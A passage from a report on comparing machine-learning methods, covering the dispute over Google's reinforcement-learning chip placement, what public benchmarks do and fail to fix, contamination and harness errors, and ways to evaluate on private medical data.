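proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

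Somebody has to choose the weights λ and γ. The proxy is necessary because the program needs tens of thousands of attempts, and a commercial design tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout. Before the test, the program trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's own AI processors, called TPUs. It then had up to six hours to train on each new block.

### The 2021 results

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their layouts for five other TPU blocks with those of Google's engineers and those of RePlAce, a free academic program. A commercial tool placed the standard cells around the macros in each layout and measured the result. The table shows the number of blocks on which Google's method did better.

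| Measure | Better than the engineers | Better than RePlAce |
|---|---|---|
| Worst delay (how late the latest signal arrives) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total delay (all late arrivals added up) | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Horizontal congestion | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5, one tie |
| Area | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Power | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5, one tie |
| Wirelength | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Mirhoseini and colleagues treated delay and congestion as limits to stay within, and tried to minimise area, power and wire length. Their layouts and the engineers' stayed within the limits on all five blocks. Their method beat the engineers' layouts in 10 of 15 comparisons of area, power and wire length, mostly by small margins, though on block 2 it used 16% less area and 12% less power. RePlAce had the shortest wires on three blocks, but three of its five layouts broke the limits and were unusable.

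Google's researchers also tried simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck. On average, its layouts had 14.4% longer wires and 24.1% more congestion than those from Google's method. These figures are the quick estimates used in the proxy cost, and the article gives no final chip measurements for annealing.

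### What Google released

The *Nature* article offered the code on reasonable request. In January 2022 Google published it as Circuit Training. *An Open-Source Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Chip Placement* (Mirhoseini and Goldie, 2022) presented Circuit Training as an open-source version of the *Nature* method.

Outsiders still couldn't repeat the comparison. Google didn't release the five test blocks, the 20 practice blocks or its annealing code. It released the standard-cell placer and the proxy-cost calculation only as compiled programs, which people can run but not read. Mirhoseini and colleagues also reported setting both weights in the proxy cost to 0.01, but the defaults in the code were 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density.

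One chip in the article was public, an open-source processor called Ariane. Mirhoseini and colleagues used it to show the benefit of practice and the effect of random seeds, but they didn't use it to compare their method with the engineers, RePlAce or annealing.

### The first test on public designs

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) worked out what the two compiled parts did and wrote open versions of them. They used the open versions in their own annealing program but ran the reinforcement learning with Google's code. Google engineers answered their questions, and the team set both weights to 0.5 at the engineers' suggestion.

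They tested three open-source designs: Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324). They prepared each for an open 45-nanometre manufacturing technology and a commercial 12-nanometre one, which is newer and produces denser chips. The learning program trained from scratch on each design using eight graphics processors, while 320 copies of the annealing program ran for 12.5 hours.

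Annealing produced shorter wires than Google's method in five of the six tests and a lower proxy cost in four, but Google's method had less total delay in four. A commercial placer from Cadence had shorter wires in all six, by 14% to 41%. Human experts also had shorter wires on both of the larger designs. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than Google's method on each of 17 older IBM circuits.

Whether Google's method beat RePlAce depends on the measure. RePlAce couldn't handle MemPool Group, which left four tests. Google's method had a lower proxy cost in all four, but RePlAce had shorter wires in three.

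Cheng and colleagues also checked whether a low proxy cost leads to a good chip. They ranked 15 of the better Ariane layouts by proxy cost and compared that ranking with the ranking by each final measurement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.26 for wirelength and 0.05 for both power and total delay.

### Markov's critique

Igor Markov, a chip-placement specialist, collected the objections in a 2023 preprint, *The False Dawn*. An updated version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. Without running new experiments, he compared the *Nature* article with the test by Cheng and colleagues and with an unpublished 2022 study from inside Google, which had found that a better annealing program beat Google's method.

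Several of his points concern the baselines. Nobody outside Google knows how skilled the engineers were or how much effort they made. He says RePlAce was designed for millions of separate cells, but Mirhoseini and colleagues gave it cells grouped into clusters. They had reported that clustering improved RePlAce's results. The six-hour figure also leaves out the 48 hours of practice.

He also doubted that five blocks were enough, because delay measurements are noisy. Later data support his point about noise. When Cheng and colleagues ran Google's method nine times on one version of Ariane, the total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Three of those runs used the same random seed and still gave 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds. A lead of a few nanoseconds in total delay in the 2021 table could therefore be luck, though Google's method had a lower worst delay than RePlAce and the engineers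 on every block.

Markov went further and repeated allegations of fraud from a lawsuit by a former Google employee. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) deny any misconduct in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They quote a sworn statement from the case that the employee told a Google investigator he suspected fraud but had no evidence.

People on both sides had something at stake. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own article. Cheng and Kahng had helped to create RePlAce. Markov had co-written the unpublished study, and Goldie and colleagues complain that he didn't disclose his role in it or his job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. They add that a Google committee had found that the study's experiments didn't support its conclusions.

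### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues mainly object that the 2023 test did not first train the method on earlier chips. Learning from earlier chips is the method's chief advantage, and they compare the test to judging a Go program that has never seen a game. In their own experiment on Ariane, the method needed 48 hours without this training to approach the results it reached in six hours with it.

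They also object that Cheng and colleagues used less computing power than the *Nature* set-up, with 26 processes generating practice layouts instead of 512 and eight graphics processors instead of 16. They argue that training stopped too early, because none of the four training curves that Cheng and colleagues published had levelled off.

The last major complaint from Google's team is that its critics tested older designs. The TPU blocks use technology below seven nanometres, where wires become congested at lower densities, so the team says the proxy weights probably needed adjusting for the older designs. Like Google, the critics had also published results that the other side couldn't reproduce. The 12-nanometre technology is proprietary, and Google's team says it asked more than ten times for the processed 45-nanometre designs without getting them.

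Cheng and colleagues had pointed out that the released code included no scripts for pre-training on other chips. Goldie and colleagues answer that none were needed, since pre-training only means running the program on several examples. They consider the release complete, and say that another Google team reproduced the *Nature* results before publishing the code.

Google's researchers describe a blind study from May 2020 that compared their method with commercial tools. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one leading tool 13 to 4 with three ties, and another 15 to 1 with four ties. If the methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and one as uneven as 15 to 1 almost never. This is good evidence that the method suited Google's blocks in 2020, but outsiders can't examine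 the comparison because licence terms prevent Google from publishing it in full.

### *Nature*'s review

In September 2023 *Nature* attached a note to the article, warning that its performance claims were in question. A commentary published with the article was retracted by its author. According to Goldie and colleagues, a *Nature* editor told them in April 2024 that the journal had found "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum.

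At the same time, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* named the method AlphaChip and announced the release of a version pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Outsiders could now test the trained model. Markov objected that the addendum added results for only one more private block. He also noted that Google hadn't released the pre-training data, so nobody could rule out that it included a test design.

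### The second test

Cheng and colleagues answered in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They started from Google's trained version, raised the number of layout-generating processes from 26 to 256 and doubled the training to 400 rounds. They kept eight graphics processors, citing a 2022 Google paper that recommends this set-up. They also added an open academic seven-nanometre technology, bringing the total to nine tests of the three designs, and improved their annealing program so that it periodically copies its best layouts and continues from them.

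Annealing had shorter wires in seven of the nine tests and a lower proxy cost in six. Google's method had less total delay in five, going by the published table (the accompanying text says six). These are the results for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, where lower is better in every column:

| Method | Wirelength (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total delay (nanoseconds) | Proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
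| Google's method, from scratch | 47.8 | 4,822 | 1,203 | 1.057 |
| Google's method, after practice | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 0.970 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 0.878 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 | 1.151 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 1.024 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | 1.263 |

Google was right that pre-training matters here, since it shortened the wires by 31%. It also helped on the largest designs, where training from scratch sometimes failed. But on the smaller Ariane design, the program learned about as quickly without pre-training. On BlackParrot, even the pre-trained version produced longer wires than every other method except the version trained from scratch.

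The most direct test used Google's own seven-nanometre version of Ariane, the only test design that Google had released. Cheng and colleagues first checked their installation of Google's method and got a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 of Google's best published run. Annealing reached 0.750. Its estimated wire length was 14% shorter than that of Google's method, and that of Cadence's placer was 21% shorter. The wire lengths are estimates because Google's file lacks the timing and layout details needed for a full set of chip measurements.

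Goldie and colleagues had said that the commercial placer might have copied their ideas, so Cheng and colleagues tested versions of the placer from 2019 onwards on the Ariane processor design, using an academic seven-nanometre technology. The 2019 version already produced wires 13% shorter than Google's trained program did.

Some of Google's objections are still reasonable. The second test used half as many graphics processors as the *Nature* article described, and Google's program had been trained only on TPU blocks, which may not prepare it well for other chips. Cheng and colleagues also left out DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for placing the standard cells, because they wanted to evaluate the original claim. That made sense for judging the 2021 article, but their main results don't cover the method as Google now recommends using it.

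Researchers still build on Google's idea. *EGGPlacer* (2026) calls Google's work pioneering but lists the resources needed for training as a major problem for this type of method. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that AlphaChip learns inefficiently from its attempts. Many newer methods are hard to compare with either side's results. For example, *PhysEDA* (2026) tests its learned placer on a design from a 2005 contest, using estimated wirelength. Goldie and colleagues consider old designs unrepresentative, and Cheng and colleagues complain that papers using them don't report final chip measurements.

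### What a shared test set would have settled

If the five TPU blocks had been public, outsiders could have checked whether Google's annealing baseline was too weak. Google's version used three types of move, while Cheng and colleagues' version uses five and starts from better layouts. Their program takes less than 12 hours per design. Its wins on public designs suggest that Google's baseline was weak but don't prove that it would win on the TPU blocks.

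Shared designs would also have exposed how much of the 2021 result was noise, because anyone could have repeated the runs. They would have let RePlAce's developers choose its settings on the actual test blocks. (Goldie and colleagues say they did consult Kahng about the settings before publication.)

The two sides largely stopped disagreeing about whether Google's method benefits from a commercial tool's starting positions once both had run the experiment. The method uses these rough positions to group the standard cells, and in 2023 Cheng and colleagues found that good ones shortened the wires by 7% to 10%. Goldie and colleagues objected that the test had piled every component onto one point. When they removed the starting positions properly on a TPU block, they saw no loss of quality. Cheng and colleagues then repeated their test on the seven-nanometre Ariane and also found very similar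 results with and without the starting positions.

### What it would have left open

Researchers can share a test set and still disagree about which measure matters most. In the BlackParrot table, annealing has the best proxy cost and by far the worst total delay, so whether it beats Google's method depends on which of the two measures you care about.

A fair comparison also depends on how much computing each method is allowed. If one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary ones, as Google assumed, the trained program used 21,507 processor-hours on BlackParrot and annealing used 896. Google could argue that this is cheap compared with months of engineers' time. Its critics could answer that annealing would also improve with 24 times as much computing.

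The two sides would also still disagree about which chips to test on. Ariane is public and both sides have used it, but it is a fairly easy design. When Cheng and colleagues randomly swapped macros of the same size, wire length grew by 16% on Ariane and 34% on BlackParrot. A test set of only easy designs would make good and bad methods look more alike than they are.

Google's strongest evidence is that it used the method's layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that three successive TPU generations used them for 10, 15 and 25 blocks, with a growing lead over human experts. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its article. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the chips are a multi-billion-dollar project and the TPU team took a long time to trust the method. Their argument is plausible, but it shows only that the layouts were good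 enough for Google to use. Annealing or a newer commercial tool might have done better on the same blocks, but only Google can test this.

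## What do public benchmarks fix, and what do they leave unfixed?

Google and its critics settled one of their arguments about chip placement after both ran the same experiment. People build public benchmarks so that a whole field can settle arguments this way. The idea took shape in American speech recognition research in the 1980s.

### Shared tasks

The error rate of a speech recogniser depends heavily on the speakers, the vocabulary and the background noise. A laboratory that tested on its own recordings therefore couldn't show that its system was better than anyone else's. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, credits Charles Wayne with the solution. Wayne managed a speech programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. He had the standards institute NIST create shared speech datasets, and he judged the programme by how well systems did on them.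 One early dataset, TIMIT, contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences.

Laboratories such as BBN, Carnegie Mellon and SRI took part in a series of tests from March 1987 onwards. The usual metric was the word error rate:

WER = (words substituted + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

*Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013) describes how researchers moved to harder tasks over time, from an artificial task with 1,000 words to dictation, then to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Laboratories could now compare error rates on the same task, but still not across tasks, since a good system makes more mistakes on a telephone call than on a read sentence.

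The statistician Donoho (2017) calls this arrangement the Common Task Framework, a name he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. It needs public training data, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who runs their prediction rules on test data they can't see. Because the test data is shared, differences in difficulty between datasets don't affect the comparison. The referee calculates every score the same way and stops competitors from tuning on the answers.

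The ImageNet challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, gave image recognition a public benchmark. Entrants received the same 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each test image. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet missed with all five guesses on 15.3% of the test images, while the best competing entry missed on 26.2%. Both were tested on the same images, so easier photographs could not explain the gap.

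CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, has run every two years since 1994 and uses new test cases each time. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. Teams therefore can't have trained on the answers, and their scores within one round are comparable. Scores from different rounds are harder to compare because the proteins differ.

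Donoho calls the framework the "secret sauce" of machine learning. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023), he adds that progress seems much slower in fields that lack shared data, code or challenges, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. He also estimates that the world's computing capacity grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones arrived, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from shared tasks.

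### A collection of datasets is not a benchmark

Many so-called benchmarks fix much less than these contests did. In *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology*, Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks for machine learning in the sciences and often found a dataset with no concrete task, code that didn't reproduce the results, or undefined metrics. Their definition of a benchmark requires a precise task, data with a fixed split, a metric, a reference solution, and instructions for reproducing that solution.

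Even a public dataset can exist in conflicting versions. The Iris dataset, which records the measurements of 150 flowers, is one of the most widely used in machine learning. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues report in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that several versions with different measurements for the same flowers circulated for years before anyone noticed. Published scores on Iris are therefore not necessarily comparable.

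Scores on a public dataset can still be hard to compare if it has no official test split. German Credit has records of 1,000 bank customers, and the task is to predict who is a bad risk. *BenchMake* (Barnard, 2025) points out that the original data has no official split, so researchers typically set aside a random 20% for testing. Suppose two teams use an identical method that is right for 75% of customers. Each team tests on its own random 200 customers, so each score has a standard error of about three percentage points. The two teams would typically publish scores three or four points apart for the same method.

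Barnard's remedy is software that always picks the same test cases from a given file. The software is designed to choose unusual cases, so scores on them should normally be lower than scores on a random split, and they can't be compared with older results.

Even with a fixed split, laboratories can calculate the score differently. If someone says "I'll pay twenty dollars" and a recogniser writes "I will pay 20 dollars", a strict word-by-word comparison finds two substitutions and one addition. That is three errors against four spoken words, a word error rate of 75%, for a transcript with no real mistake. A program that first expands contractions and writes all numbers the same way gives 0%. Two laboratories could therefore use the same recordings and the same formula and still publish scores that can't be compared.

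An evaluation harness fixes these choices in software that everyone runs. The Open ASR Leaderboard, for example, applies one set of spelling rules and one error calculation to more than 60 speech recognisers. *SURE-EVAL* (2026) also records the hardware, the limits on how a model produces its text, the output format and the version of the scoring software. Language-model researchers have similar software, such as lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. Scores from different harnesses, or from different versions of the same one, may still differ.

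Researchers also can't use an evaluation harness without its data and models. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined a Central Kurdish speech system whose evaluation code is public. The code needs a trained speech recogniser that isn't public, so outsiders can't recalculate the intelligibility scores. They can't repeat the listening tests either, because the test sentences are unpublished.

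### OpenML, Croissant Tasks and Papers with Code

OpenML is a free platform that hosts datasets and handles much of the testing. For each dataset, it defines tasks that specify what to predict and how to split the data into training and test sets. Researchers download a task, train a model on their own computers and upload its prediction for every test case. The server then calculates the metrics. Anyone can download the predictions and compare two models case by case.

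OpenML doesn't act as a full referee, because the test answers come with the download. Nothing stops a researcher from tuning on them.

Few researchers use the part that makes scores comparable. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025), in *OpenML*, read 1,528 papers that cite the platform:

| What the paper did with OpenML | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used its datasets | 1,127 | 73.8% |
| Used one of its benchmark suites (fixed sets of tasks) | 194 | 12.7% |
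| Used results that other people had uploaded | 66 | 4.3% |
| Uploaded experimental results | 27 | 1.8% |

Only about seven of the 27 papers in the last row were written without a core member of OpenML. Bischl and colleagues explain that researchers get little credit for uploading results and must first link each experiment to a task and a registered description of the algorithm. The platform also lacks steady funding. Its volunteers used to guarantee that old experiments would keep working with its servers, but they found this unsustainable.

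A newer approach is to describe evaluations in a format that any software can read. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a format, which puts a problem and its solutions in separate files. For the exam questions in MMLU, the problem file names the dataset, requires each answer to be a letter from A to D, and specifies accuracy as the metric. A team that tests a model submits a second file with the model, its outputs and its score. A program can check that this file includes everything the problem file requires. Existing harnesses tie their tasks to their own code, but any of them could in principle read these files.

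Benjelloun and colleagues tried the format on five benchmark papers from NeurIPS 2025. An AI agent that saw only the files implemented 97.1% of the evaluation metrics correctly, compared with 90% for an agent that saw only the papers. The whole gap comes from one benchmark of brain scans; both agents got everything right on the other four. The agents reproduced one model per paper, with up to three hints from a person. All five papers had earned a talk or a spotlight at the conference, so they were probably well documented. Benjelloun and colleagues present this as an early test, and they expect that few authors will write the files until conferences require them.

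For years, Papers with Code was the easiest place to find the best published score on a benchmark. In 2024, Longjohn and colleagues listed it among six widely used repositories for machine-learning datasets. Meta, which owned the site, closed it in July 2025 and redirected its address to GitHub. Also in July 2025, Bischl and colleagues published their plan to connect OpenML to Papers with Code. Hugging Face opened a list of trending papers as a successor to the site.

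The loss matters, but less than it may seem, because the site's tables collected scores that authors had reported, and nobody reran the methods under one protocol. Any table of copied numbers has this weakness, including the leaderboard that Ritzert has since compiled for graph learning. But the site's tables showed at a glance which datasets a field used, and a team now has to work that out from the papers.

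### Contamination and repeated testing

Anyone can train on a public test set, by accident or on purpose. In CIFAR-100, a popular collection of small photographs, 10% of the test images have duplicates in the training set. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which removing the duplicates lowered models' scores by up to 14% of their original value.

Duplicates can also change which model scores higher. Suppose 10% of the test images are duplicates of training images, and model A labels 72% of new images correctly while model B labels 70% correctly. If B has memorised every duplicate and A has memorised none, B scores 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73%, and A still scores 72%.

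Contamination is hard to avoid when data is scarce. The review of Kurdish speech resources warns that one public corpus contains another paper's evaluation data, so anyone who trains a model on the corpus also trains it on that test data.

When thousands of researchers test on the same public cases and publish whatever scores best, they might gradually select methods that suit those particular cases. The 2019 paper "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested this with new images collected in the same way as the originals. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed almost the same. If selection had caused the drop, the most heavily selected models should have lost the most, and they didn't. The new images were probably slightly harder.

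Liao and colleagues report similar findings for several other benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 and more than 100 competitions on the site Kaggle. Even a decade of repeated testing had caused little or no overfitting. Most of this evidence concerns classification, and they caution that overfitting may be worse when a model predicts a number.

The size of the test set helps to explain why ImageNet held up. Researchers usually test on 50,000 of its images, which gives a standard error of 0.19 points at an accuracy of 75%. If 1,000 teams submitted equally good models, luck alone would put the best score about 3.2 standard errors, or 0.6 points, above the average. That is much less than the improvements on ImageNet since 2012. On 200 customers from German Credit, the standard error at the same accuracy is three points, and the same gap would be about ten points.

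Repeated testing does much less harm on a big test set than on a small one. It also does less harm when every method benefits equally, though the SMOTE papers suggest that some authors give their own method more tries.

### Faulty datasets stay in use

The German Credit dataset has been public since 1994, and its documentation mixes up or wrongly describes the categories of eight variables, including whether a customer rents or owns a home. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the data's origins and published a corrected version in 2019, but Longjohn and colleagues say researchers have continued to use the old one widely.

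The errors are in the descriptions of the numbers, so the accuracies of classifiers run on the same file can still be compared. But a researcher who asks whether a model treats tenants unfairly could easily mistake other customers for tenants.

Researchers also keep using datasets after their creators have withdrawn them. Longjohn and colleagues cite a case study of six prominent withdrawals. In three of them, including the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M, the creators gave no reason, so researchers couldn't tell whether using an old copy was acceptable.

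Researchers keep using faulty datasets partly because earlier methods were scored on them. A team that switches to a corrected version can no longer compare its results directly with those scores. It could run its own method and one older method on both versions to show how much the correction matters.

### The winner depends on the choice of datasets

Most benchmarks combine several datasets, and a different selection can produce a different winner. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) studied how few datasets are enough. For time-series classification, where models label sequences such as heartbeats, they started with a ranking of models on 112 datasets and chose five of those datasets using only properties of the data. The ranking on those five had a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

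On 30 datasets for recommender systems, however, choosing datasets carefully was barely better than picking them at random. Even the time-series result depends on choosing datasets by a rule that ignores the models' scores. An author who chooses five datasets after seeing the results can get a very different ranking.

Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, examined the same problem within single benchmarks. They studied fault diagnosis in microservices, the small programs that together make up a large web application. When the application fails, a fault-diagnosis method uses measurements from all the services to rank the likely causes. Hu and colleagues ran 16 methods on 11 test systems from three public benchmarks. In seven of 23 pairs of published methods, the method with the better average did worse than the other on at least one system.

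Hu and colleagues propose spotting unreliable leads by comparing a method's average lead with its standard deviation across systems. When the average was larger, the lead held on every system in 14 of 15 pairs. When it was smaller, the lead reversed on at least one system in six of eight pairs.

This pattern is partly a result of arithmetic. With three systems, no single lead can be more than 1.15 standard deviations below the average, so an average lead larger than that can't reverse on any of them. The rule also failed to predict results on a system that Hu and colleagues had left out of the calculation. Four of 19 choices were wrong when the average lead was larger than the standard deviation, and four of 17 were wrong when it wasn't. The variation is worth publishing because it describes the tested systems, but it is little help in predicting results on another system.

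### How a public benchmark can still give the wrong winner

The same audit shows how much a harness can leave open. One of the benchmarks, RCAEval, includes two tables of measurements for each failure. Its documentation matches the smaller table, but its software reads the larger one. Hu and colleagues ran two published methods, CIRCA and RCD, on both:

| Test application | Table | CIRCA | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|
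| Sock Shop | Smaller | 0.704 | 0.389 |
| Sock Shop | Larger | 0.200 | 0.296 |
| Train Ticket | Smaller | 0.328 | 0.088 |
| Train Ticket | Larger | 0.000 | 0.091 |

On the same failures, CIRCA clearly wins with one table and RCD wins with the other. A researcher could honestly publish either result. Hu and colleagues admit that they too began with the larger table, and noticed only because another method's scores didn't match the published ones.

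Other mistakes produced scores without any error message. CausalRCA depends on a software package that later dropped a function the method needs. With the newer package, CausalRCA returned the services in the order of the input columns, and the harness scored that order as a diagnosis. Separately, 50 of 125 input tables had a duplicated column heading, which lowered CIRCA's accuracy on one application from 0.672 to 0.432. The maintainers of RCAEval have since fixed both problems.

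Scores also depend on how failures are counted. TraceRCA crashed on 17 of 90 cases. Its accuracy is 0.533 if those cases count as wrong answers. Hu and colleagues could match the published figure of 0.66 only by leaving the 17 cases out.

### Missing predictions

Readers could catch many such problems if authors published each method's answer for every test case. Hu and colleagues read 23 papers on fault diagnosis and, in early October 2026, checked what the authors had released. They could access the material for 21. None of the 21 included every method's answers on every dataset in its main comparison. Seven included some answers, but three of these covered only a single demonstration case, and three covered only the authors' own method. The seventh covered every method, but only in a simulation study.

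The 23 papers are a convenience sample that one of the researchers checked, so the result may not hold for other fields. They also come from a field with public benchmarks, where sharing the answers raises no privacy problem.

Without those answers, readers can't calculate how certain a lead is. On one application with 125 failures, a method called BARO found the right culprit in 92 cases and CIRCA in 84, which gives BARO a lead of 6.4 points. Readers who know only these totals can't tell how often the methods disagreed:

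| Cases only BARO got right | Cases only CIRCA got right | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2.2 points | 2.9 |
| 41 | 33 | 6.9 points | 0.9 |

Both rows fit the published totals. By the formula for paired comparisons given earlier in this report, the lead in the first row is very unlikely to be luck, but the lead in the second could easily be. A file with 125 lines per method would show which row is correct. Hu and colleagues released such a file, with 19,893 rows.

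### Do benchmarks encourage narrow progress?

Critics object that researchers who compete on a benchmark improve their scores without getting better at the real task. The textbook that describes Wayne's programme says shared tests made "hill climbing" possible, meaning that researchers could keep whichever changes improved the score. Those changes may not help with the real task. Speech researchers used to estimate that their systems performed two to four times worse in real use than in an official evaluation.

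BARO is a vivid example from the microservice audit. It was the best published method on Sock Shop, with an accuracy of 0.848. On a second collection of failures from the same application, its accuracy was 0.067. The new data included disk activity, and BARO blamed the database's disk in 81 of 90 cases, whatever had actually gone wrong. (It still put the real culprit among its top three in 96% of cases, so it was less useless than the headline score suggests.)

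A benchmark can also narrow what a field works on. Donoho argues that other designs could have matched AlexNet in 2012, but AlexNet won the contest, so researchers and money followed its approach. This is speculation that can't be tested, though winners plausibly attract more attention than their lead deserves.

The usual reply is that a private test is no more representative than a public one. The Shanghai records are the best guide to that one hospital, but they are one more narrow test of whether one method generally beats another. The second sepsis model's AUROC varied by ten points across four US health systems, so a paper that tested it at only one of them could easily have misled the others.

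Private tests have one advantage over a popular benchmark: they don't all share the same quirks. A hundred hospitals that each tested the same two methods on their own patients would learn more about how the methods compare than a hundred teams competing on MIMIC would. But this works only if the hospitals test the same methods in the same way, and papers with private data seldom do. The geospatial papers used 401 benchmarks but had few methods in common, so readers can conclude little from comparing their results.

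The strongest reason to prefer public tests is that outsiders can find their mistakes. Outsiders found the duplicates in CIFAR-100, the scrambled categories in German Credit and the wrong input table in RCAEval because they could download the files. Private datasets presumably contain similar mistakes, since the people who assemble them are no more careful. If the Shanghai records had a duplicated column heading that made a competitor's model perform badly, only the hospital could find the error, and its own model would look better because of it.

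## How can methods be compared when the data must stay private?

Team A's hospital can't publish its patients' records, but outsiders can still test their methods on those records. The ways to do this differ mainly in who runs the code and what leaves the hospital.

| Arrangement | Who runs the methods | What the data owner gives out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for approved researchers | The researchers | A copy of the records | Teams prepare the same records differently |
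| Scoring server | The researchers | Test cases without answers, then scores | Repeated submissions reveal the answers |
| Sending the model to the data | The data owner | Scores | Set-up takes weeks, and outsiders can't inspect the data |
| Synthetic copy | The researchers | Artificial records | Methods may rank differently on the copy |
| Released predictions | The original authors | One prediction and outcome per patient | Nobody can add a new method |
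| Outside evaluator | The evaluator | A copy of the records, to one trusted party | Someone has to pay the evaluator |

### Access for approved researchers

Researchers with approved access to a database such as MIMIC can run any method on the records, tune it and examine its mistakes. No other arrangement allows outsiders to do so much. The hospital no longer controls the copies, so it relies on the data use agreement that the researchers sign. Teams may still choose different patients from the same files, but the data owner can prevent that by publishing a fixed list of test patients.

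Some researchers think even this much control makes for a poor benchmark. Mráz and colleagues argue that benchmark data should need no approval, come with working scripts and stay in one stable place. They also object to data from closed competitions and temporary sites, which can vanish without notice. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a review of data about students, notes that guidelines from the publisher Springer Nature discourage formal application processes. One dataset it considers too restricted to count as open has a licence that requires recipients to destroy their copy within 30 days. A team that needed seven weeks to rebuild five competing methods couldn't finish before that deadline, or rerun anything if a critic later found a mistake.

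Temporary sources seem to be a bigger problem than application processes. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that 29.8% of the datasets in its collection had no publicly accessible source. Most of these were company data that nobody had meant to release. Among the datasets with an identified source, 12.4% had dead links and 2.2% pointed to contests that had closed, while only 1.1% were available on request. An application may take a team days or weeks, but a dead link can make the comparison permanently impossible.

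### How a scoring server leaks its answers

A scoring server, like the one for the GLUE language tests, hides the answers but not the test cases, so it suits medical data only if the hospital can release everything except the outcome. The Prostate Cancer DREAM Challenge of 2015 worked this way, with data on about 2,000 patients from four clinical trials. Entrants had to predict survival, which the organisers withheld for the patients used in scoring. One team reports in *Survival prognosis and variable selection* that, because the organisers disclosed how the scoring worked, it could imitate the scoring on the released data and tune its model without using the server.

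Every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Suppose a server holds 1,000 yes-or-no answers and reports accuracy to a tenth of a point. A team submits a file, changes one answer and submits it again. If the score rises by 0.1 points, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each answer, the team can learn all of them in about 1,000 submissions.

A cheater can do a lot with fewer submissions. Suppose half of the answers are "yes". The team submits files of random guesses, each of which scores about 50%, with some luck either way. It reverses every file that scored below 50%, so that all its files are now slightly better than chance on these cases. Then it takes a majority vote of the files for each case. With k submissions and n test cases, the expected accuracy of the vote is roughly

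Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Submissions | Accuracy on 1,000 hidden cases | Accuracy on 10,000 hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% |

The team has no model, and the same method would be right half the time on new cases. Honest teams also pick up information about the test answers, though more slowly, when they keep the changes that raised their score and drop those that lowered it.

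Organisers have two main defences. One is to limit submissions, which works better on a large test set. The other is to show scores on one hidden set during the contest and rank the teams on a second set that nobody has seen scores for. The majority vote would score about 50% on the second set. The second set gives full protection only if each team gets one try on it. In the contest on predicting premature births described in *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge*, each team could make five submissions and see its results on the test data, and its best submission counted. Five tries reveal very little about the test data, and every team had the same number, but the winning score is probably still a little too high because it is the best of several tries.

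A server's score also doesn't show how a team produced its predictions. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) say in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* that, in their experience, some researchers use undisclosed tricks, such as combining several models, on benchmarks with hidden answers, then present the method without those tricks on a public dataset. The server's score is correct, but it is for a different method from the one in the paper.

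### Sending the method to the data

If the records are confidential, researchers can send their program to the data owner, who runs it and returns the score. The DREAM Challenges, a series of biomedical prediction contests, have used this approach several times. *The PEGS DREAM Challenge* (Akhtari, Falk and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. PEGS is a study of nearly 20,000 people in North Carolina, and contestants used questionnaires, genomes and data on pollution near participants' homes to predict who had high cholesterol.

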